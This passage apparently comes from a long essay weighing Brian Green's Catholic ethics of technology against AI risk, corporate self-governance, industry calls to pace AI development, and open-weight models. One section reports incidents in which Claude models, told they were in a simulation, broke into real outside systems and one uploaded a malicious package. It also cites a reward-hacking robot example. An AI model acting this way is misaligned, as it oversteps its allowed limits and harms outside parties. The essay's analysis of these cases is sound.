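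Leo's concerns overlap with Green's argument about de-skilling. Kim Daniels, who moderated the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, said that Leo identifies in the encyclical a danger to moral judgment and will when people can get an answer by pushing a button. Green replied that love matters more to being human than intelligence does. He then repeated his earlier point that as people become more powerful, they have to be ethical "better than we've ever done it before". He mentioned that some people call AI "the final exam", after a history in which humanity had only been "dabbling in ethics". The comparison is slightly misleading because an exam ends, while Green himself called ethics a constant struggle in 2018.

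The encyclical is more positive about weakness than Green's favourite sentence is. Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist on the same panel, said Leo teaches that people often flourish through weakness and vulnerability, because they learn love and humility by caring for others and needing care themselves. If this is right, technology that removed every weakness would also remove some of the opportunities people have to acquire good judgment.

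Baggot also pointed to paragraph 117, which he read as a warning against sacrificing actual people for a vision of humanity's future. He was thinking of embryo selection, but the warning also fits Cremer and Kemp's worry about efforts to prevent catastrophe.

### Harm that nobody chose

Green's theory is about human choices. When he discusses addictive apps in his list of sixteen issues, he insists that the people who make the apps are to blame, not the AIs. This view works less well when an AI does something its makers did not want.

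Anthropic reported four such cases involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models broke into real outside systems during security tests. They had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

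People trained the models, designed the tests and set up the connection badly. If Green means only that people are responsible for what their machines do, the incidents are consistent with his view. But he also describes AI as making people more effective at what they decide to do. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to break into those systems, so better desires alone would not have prevented the break-ins.

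Green knew about this kind of problem in 2018, when he quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might switch off its vision. Green treated this as a problem of whether a technology works, separate from the danger of evil uses. He also mentioned the "value alignment problem", the risk that an AI will act against human wishes, but turned to moral de-skilling in the next sentence. He was sceptical of fears of a robot rebellion, which he said assumed either that machines could have consciousness and volition or that people would hack them on a large scale. The Anthropic incidents happened without a rebellion, because systems pursued a task too hard and ignored signs that something was wrong.

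Judgment alone is therefore not enough to constrain AI. A ruler who decides to leave nuclear missiles in their silos can normally expect them to stay there. A company that decides its AI should not attack anyone also needs the AI to follow that decision, which is partly an engineering problem. Green could rightly answer that releasing a system its makers can't reliably direct is itself a bad choice. But to judge that choice, the makers have to know how reliable the system is, and good character doesn't give them that knowledge.

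### What he called mythology

In his 2017 essay on risk, Green rejected the hope that AI would save humanity. He described people who see AI as a cure for everything and expect a singularity or "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, to make it "god-like and salvific in its goodness". He called this hope "mere mythology", but he was not dismissing the intelligence explosion itself. In the same essay, he listed AI among the human-made sources of catastrophic risk.

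AI is now speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. OpenAI reported the same month that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March.

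None of this contradicts what Green wrote in 2017, because speeding up research doesn't make its results good. His later list allows for an explosion, since he sees "no reason why the improvement of AI would stop at AGI". He compares the arrival of something smarter than people to what happened when *Homo sapiens* met other human species, which either merged with it or died out.

The acceleration makes Green's older worry more urgent. He told the Beatrice Institute that every generation has to learn morality again, and a generation takes about twenty-five years. Anthropic's models doubled their rate of improvement in less than three years.

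## How does Green want people to close the gap?

Green wants the people who make technology to govern themselves, and wants the rest of society to govern them if they refuse. He explains why with a story about AI researchers, which he told in an April 2019 talk and included in his 2020 essay. The group was discussing an imaginary program that could read as well as a clever high school student, and whether its makers should release it freely. The researchers thought of good uses, such as getting through email. Green said a totalitarian government could use it to monitor everyone's messages. They answered that this would be illegal. He said it would certainly happen in other countries, and they replied that this was beyond their control.

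The researchers couldn't control a foreign government, but they could control the matter at issue, which was whether it got their program. A better defence would have been that the government could soon get a similar program from somebody else, but Green's story leaves that argument out.

Green calls technologists the "first and best line of defense" because they understand a technology and are there when it is made. If they won't think about misuse, other people will have to, and he expects the resulting regulation to be excessive and badly designed. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 12* (2023), he added that technologists make the best decisions only if they have the right training and incentives, and said that most have "about zero formal ethics training". The right incentives are hard to ensure, since an engineer who owns shares in the company may understand its product better than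 any regulator and still be the wrong person to decide whether to sell it.

Green wants technologists to ask how their work can make it easier to do good and harder to do evil. These questions are useful because engineers can answer them by changing a design, not just by approving or rejecting it. The makers of the reading program could offer it as a service for one person's inbox and block anyone who fed in a million strangers' messages. The questions are less helpful when the same feature makes both good and evil easier, because they include no way to weigh one against the other.

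### Three ways to reduce catastrophic risk

In the abstract of his 2016 paper, Green proposes three strategies for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. He would confine their research and development to professionals in science, technology and engineering, steer development towards good uses, and prepare to respond to disasters and recover from them. He wants professional societies to play key roles in all three.

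One reason to confine a dangerous technology to professionals is that fewer people could then misuse it. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it for mass murder. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% a year. If 10 million have access, at least one almost certainly will. But professionals aren't always safe. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and the researchers in Green's story were professionals too. Professional societies can set standards and expel members, but in most places a programmer can work without belonging to one.

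Steering means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Green noted in 2017 that secular philosophers had recently taken up this idea, and claimed that Catholic teaching had contained it for centuries. He cites Pope Francis's request for better ways to store renewable energy. It is easy to favour batteries over warheads because they are separate technologies. AI is harder to steer because a model that can find software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

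As an example of preparation, Green wrote that the San Francisco Bay Area could prepare for rising seas by damming the Golden Gate for tens of billions of dollars, building hundreds of miles of levees, or abandoning property to the water. For worse disasters, he has studied underwater refuges, and he wants settlements in space because he thinks nowhere on Earth is remote enough to escape some risks, including AI. A space settlement would protect people well against a pandemic but much less against a hostile AI, which could presumably build rockets to reach it.

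### Giving up the desire

Green recommends relinquishing the worst technologies, which means deciding not to develop or keep them and giving up the desire for them. He cites Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy proposed limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Probe Ministries' *Does the Future Need Us?*).

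Green puts more emphasis on desire. In 2015 he quoted a similar demand from Pope John XXIII, who wrote in 1963 that nuclear disarmament must be thorough and "reach men's very souls". The reason is practical as well as spiritual, because a government that scraps its warheads but still wants them will keep the designs and the engineers. But a country can give up nuclear weapons without a change of heart. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990, when the threats that had led it to build them were fading.

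Green wants people to give up only the powers they can't control. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, objected that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". That is a good objection to giving up technology in general, but Green's proposal is narrower. A country could still suffer if it were the only one to give up such a power, which is why he also asks people to coordinate globally.

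### Procedures for companies

In *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, a handbook written in cooperation with the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023) set out procedures for self-government. They assume that very few people want to harm the world, and ask why companies full of decent people do harm anyway. Their answers include leaders who make only symbolic gestures, staff who lack the necessary skills, and companies that slip back into old habits. They give Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when new leaders let an ethical culture decay. This is a better diagnosis than Green's 2017 remark that the fault is in ourselves, because it explains how good people can produce a bad result.

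The handbook has five stages. Leaders commit themselves, the company assesses its current practices, and it writes a framework of rules. It then changes its culture and its product development, and finally keeps measuring the results. One of its procedures deals with customers who misuse a product. A company selling Green's imaginary reading program could apply it like this:

1. The company bans customers from scanning people's private messages without consent, and writes the ban into the user agreement.
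2. It trains customers, explaining what harm the program could do and how the company enforces its rules.
3. It monitors use, perhaps with AI tools. When it finds that a police force seems to be scanning a whole city's messages, staff check the evidence and pass the case to someone who can act.
4. It notifies the police force and tells it what it must do to put things right.
5. It recertifies the police force if it complies. If the violation was extreme, there may be no way back.

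The procedure makes someone responsible for dealing with misuse, whereas the researchers in Green's story thought it was nobody's job. But the company still has to be willing to lose a customer. Flahaux and colleagues admit that boards "are still judged primarily on the profitability of the enterprise", and they assume that ethical conduct will benefit shareholders in the long run. It often does, because scandals are expensive, but a company's ethics matter most when acting ethically doesn't benefit shareholders.

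### What the Church can do

In *Laudato Si'*, Francis quoted Benedict XVI's statement that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Green concluded in 2015 that the Church was now "officially in the business of protecting humankind from extinction". This stretches the original, because Benedict was introducing an idea he called human ecology, which concerned embryos and the family as much as the survival of the species. Still, if the Church must protect humanity from self-destruction, it has to concern itself with nuclear war.

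Green thinks the Church can reject some technologies without being hostile to technology in general, because it has welcomed most of them. Irish monks built the earliest known tide-powered mill, and by 950 Winchester Cathedral had an organ with 400 pipes and bellows pumped by 70 men. Green describes the Church's condemnations, mainly of weapons and of reproductive technologies such as contraception and IVF, as exceptions. He admits that people can debate which technologies are bad. His history is therefore good evidence that the Church likes technology, but it does not show that the Church is right about which technologies to reject.

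Green treats the failed crossbow ban of 1139 as a forerunner of later weapons treaties, though he doesn't show that it led to them. The contrast between them suggests that a ban needs the same rules for everyone and a way to check compliance. The crossbow ban protected only fellow Christians, and a ruler who obeyed it couldn't be sure that his enemies would. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same rules to all its members and provides for inspections. Some governments have broken it, but a state has much more reason to give up a weapon when it can see that its rivals have done so.

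By 2026 Green had become less confident in both companies and regulators. In AI and Faith's *Pope Leo XIV Is the Moral Leader We Need on AI*, he and the theologian Nicholas Hayes-Mota write that neither has adequately faced the moral questions AI raises. They welcome Leo's encyclical, but point out that Leo XIII's 1891 letter on labour would have had no practical effect without the unions, politicians and ordinary workers who acted on it. Green told the host of Comment's *Technocracy and Encounter* that people in the tech industry now say they have been building the Tower of Babel and ask how to join a different project. When policy specialists asked him whether the pope made any policy recommendations, he answered that the pope was speaking more abstractly, and that it was everyone else's job to turn his ideas into policy.

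### Education or biology?

Green relies mainly on education and character to make people better. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu doubt that these are enough. Their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* begins with a worry much like his, that technology lets small groups do enormous harm. They trace the gap to human evolution in small communities, which they argue left people caring most about those close to them and about the near future, and barely more moved by a thousand deaths than by ten. They think moral education has changed this too slowly, so they want research into biomedical moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They would use it alongside education, and accept that effective methods don't yet exist.

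John Harris objected in a 2011 paper, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, that such methods could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and with it the point of doing right. He quotes Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris also thinks moral judgment depends on reasoning, so a drug that simply reduced aggression might stop someone from defending a child. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are naturally kind are no less free than anyone else. This is a good reply to the objection about freedom, since a kind upbringing also changes what people want to do. Consent is a bigger problem for them, because a person planning mass murder won't volunteer for a drug that would prevent it. A government would have to make the treatment compulsory, and unenhanced officials would decide who got which treatment.

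Green has a similar worry about transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human nature. He told Patheos that some of them consider humans defective yet trust those same humans to impose improvements on everyone. He said he had also heard some argue for government-enforced eugenics. He warned that people can use utopia, as an infinite good, to justify any finite evil, but his own rule about infinite losses has the same problem.

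He doesn't reject all enhancement, however. In 2017 he approved of people staying healthy for longer and growing in knowledge and goodness, and said it is good to make humanity "the best that it can naturally be". A voluntary treatment that helped a violent man control his temper could meet that standard. Green's disagreement with Persson and Savulescu may therefore be about how far enhancement should go and who should decide.

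### Companies that fear their rivals

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported that senior executives also signed it. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause.

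The statement is awkward for Green's order of responsibility. The technologists in his story could have restrained themselves and chose not to, whereas the employees who signed the statement wanted to be able to slow down but thought no company could do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

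Individual virtue is a weak defence here because the least restrained company sets the pace. If six leading companies each have an independent 90% chance of holding back when they should, the chance that all six do so is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The real odds may be worse, because a company that races ahead gives the others a reason to follow and may take customers and staff from those that hold back.

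Virtue can still help. Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, notes in the handbook that some technology workers have refused to work on harmful projects for reasons of conscience. If enough of a company's best engineers refused, the company could not race. Signing a public statement is a much smaller sacrifice, but it shows each worker how many others agree.

Some people who might have been expected to resist the statement welcomed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. He also said that slower development might give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, which is close to Green's idea of preparing for disaster. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the statement increased his hope "that we will manage to not die". Axios listed obstacles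 to slowing down, including fear of China and a stock market with about 40% of its value tied to AI.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework themselves, immediately. The employees had earlier asked a government to help the companies slow down. Both requests made sense, because the companies know what slowing down would involve, while governments can check whether rivals keep an agreement and punish those that don't.

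Green could reply that in 2017 he wrote that catastrophic risk calls for political cooperation as well as a change of heart. He also understands commercial pressure. When Fortune asked him about companies worried by biased AI, he answered that "the fear of going out of business trumps the fear of discrimination" (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *Why Companies are Thinking Twice About Using Artificial Intelligence*). But he presents regulation as what technologists get if they refuse to govern themselves. He should put it earlier, because companies that want to behave well may need regulation before they can afford to.

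### Models that anyone can download

Confining research to professionals is even harder when companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, copy it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company can't take the model back, and because it can't see how people use it, the handbook's procedure for misuse fails at the monitoring step.

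Training the strongest models still requires expert staff and vast numbers of chips, so governments could restrict who does it. But they can't restrict who uses a model once its weights are published. Green's strategy therefore depends on whether developers release their programs freely, the same decision the researchers in his story were discussing. He wrote that free civilization dies when technologists refuse responsibility for such decisions. Anyone can now download a model that reads better than a clever high school student, and free countries still exist, although a government that wants to read everyone's messages can now do so far more cheaply. His story supports caution about releasing powerful models, but it doesn't show that all of them should be withheld.

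AI companies have also reached little agreement on restricting open models. Days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, almost every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed "Pacing the Frontier", said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). An American ban would not stop Chinese companies from publishing open models.

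Green also has his own reason to hesitate about confining models. He shares Lewis's worry about the power some people hold over others, and a few companies and governments would gain a great deal of that power if only they could use the best models. Confinement is easiest to defend when it is temporary and applies to models that could help someone kill on a large scale. While only companies' private models have the most dangerous abilities, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else can exploit them.
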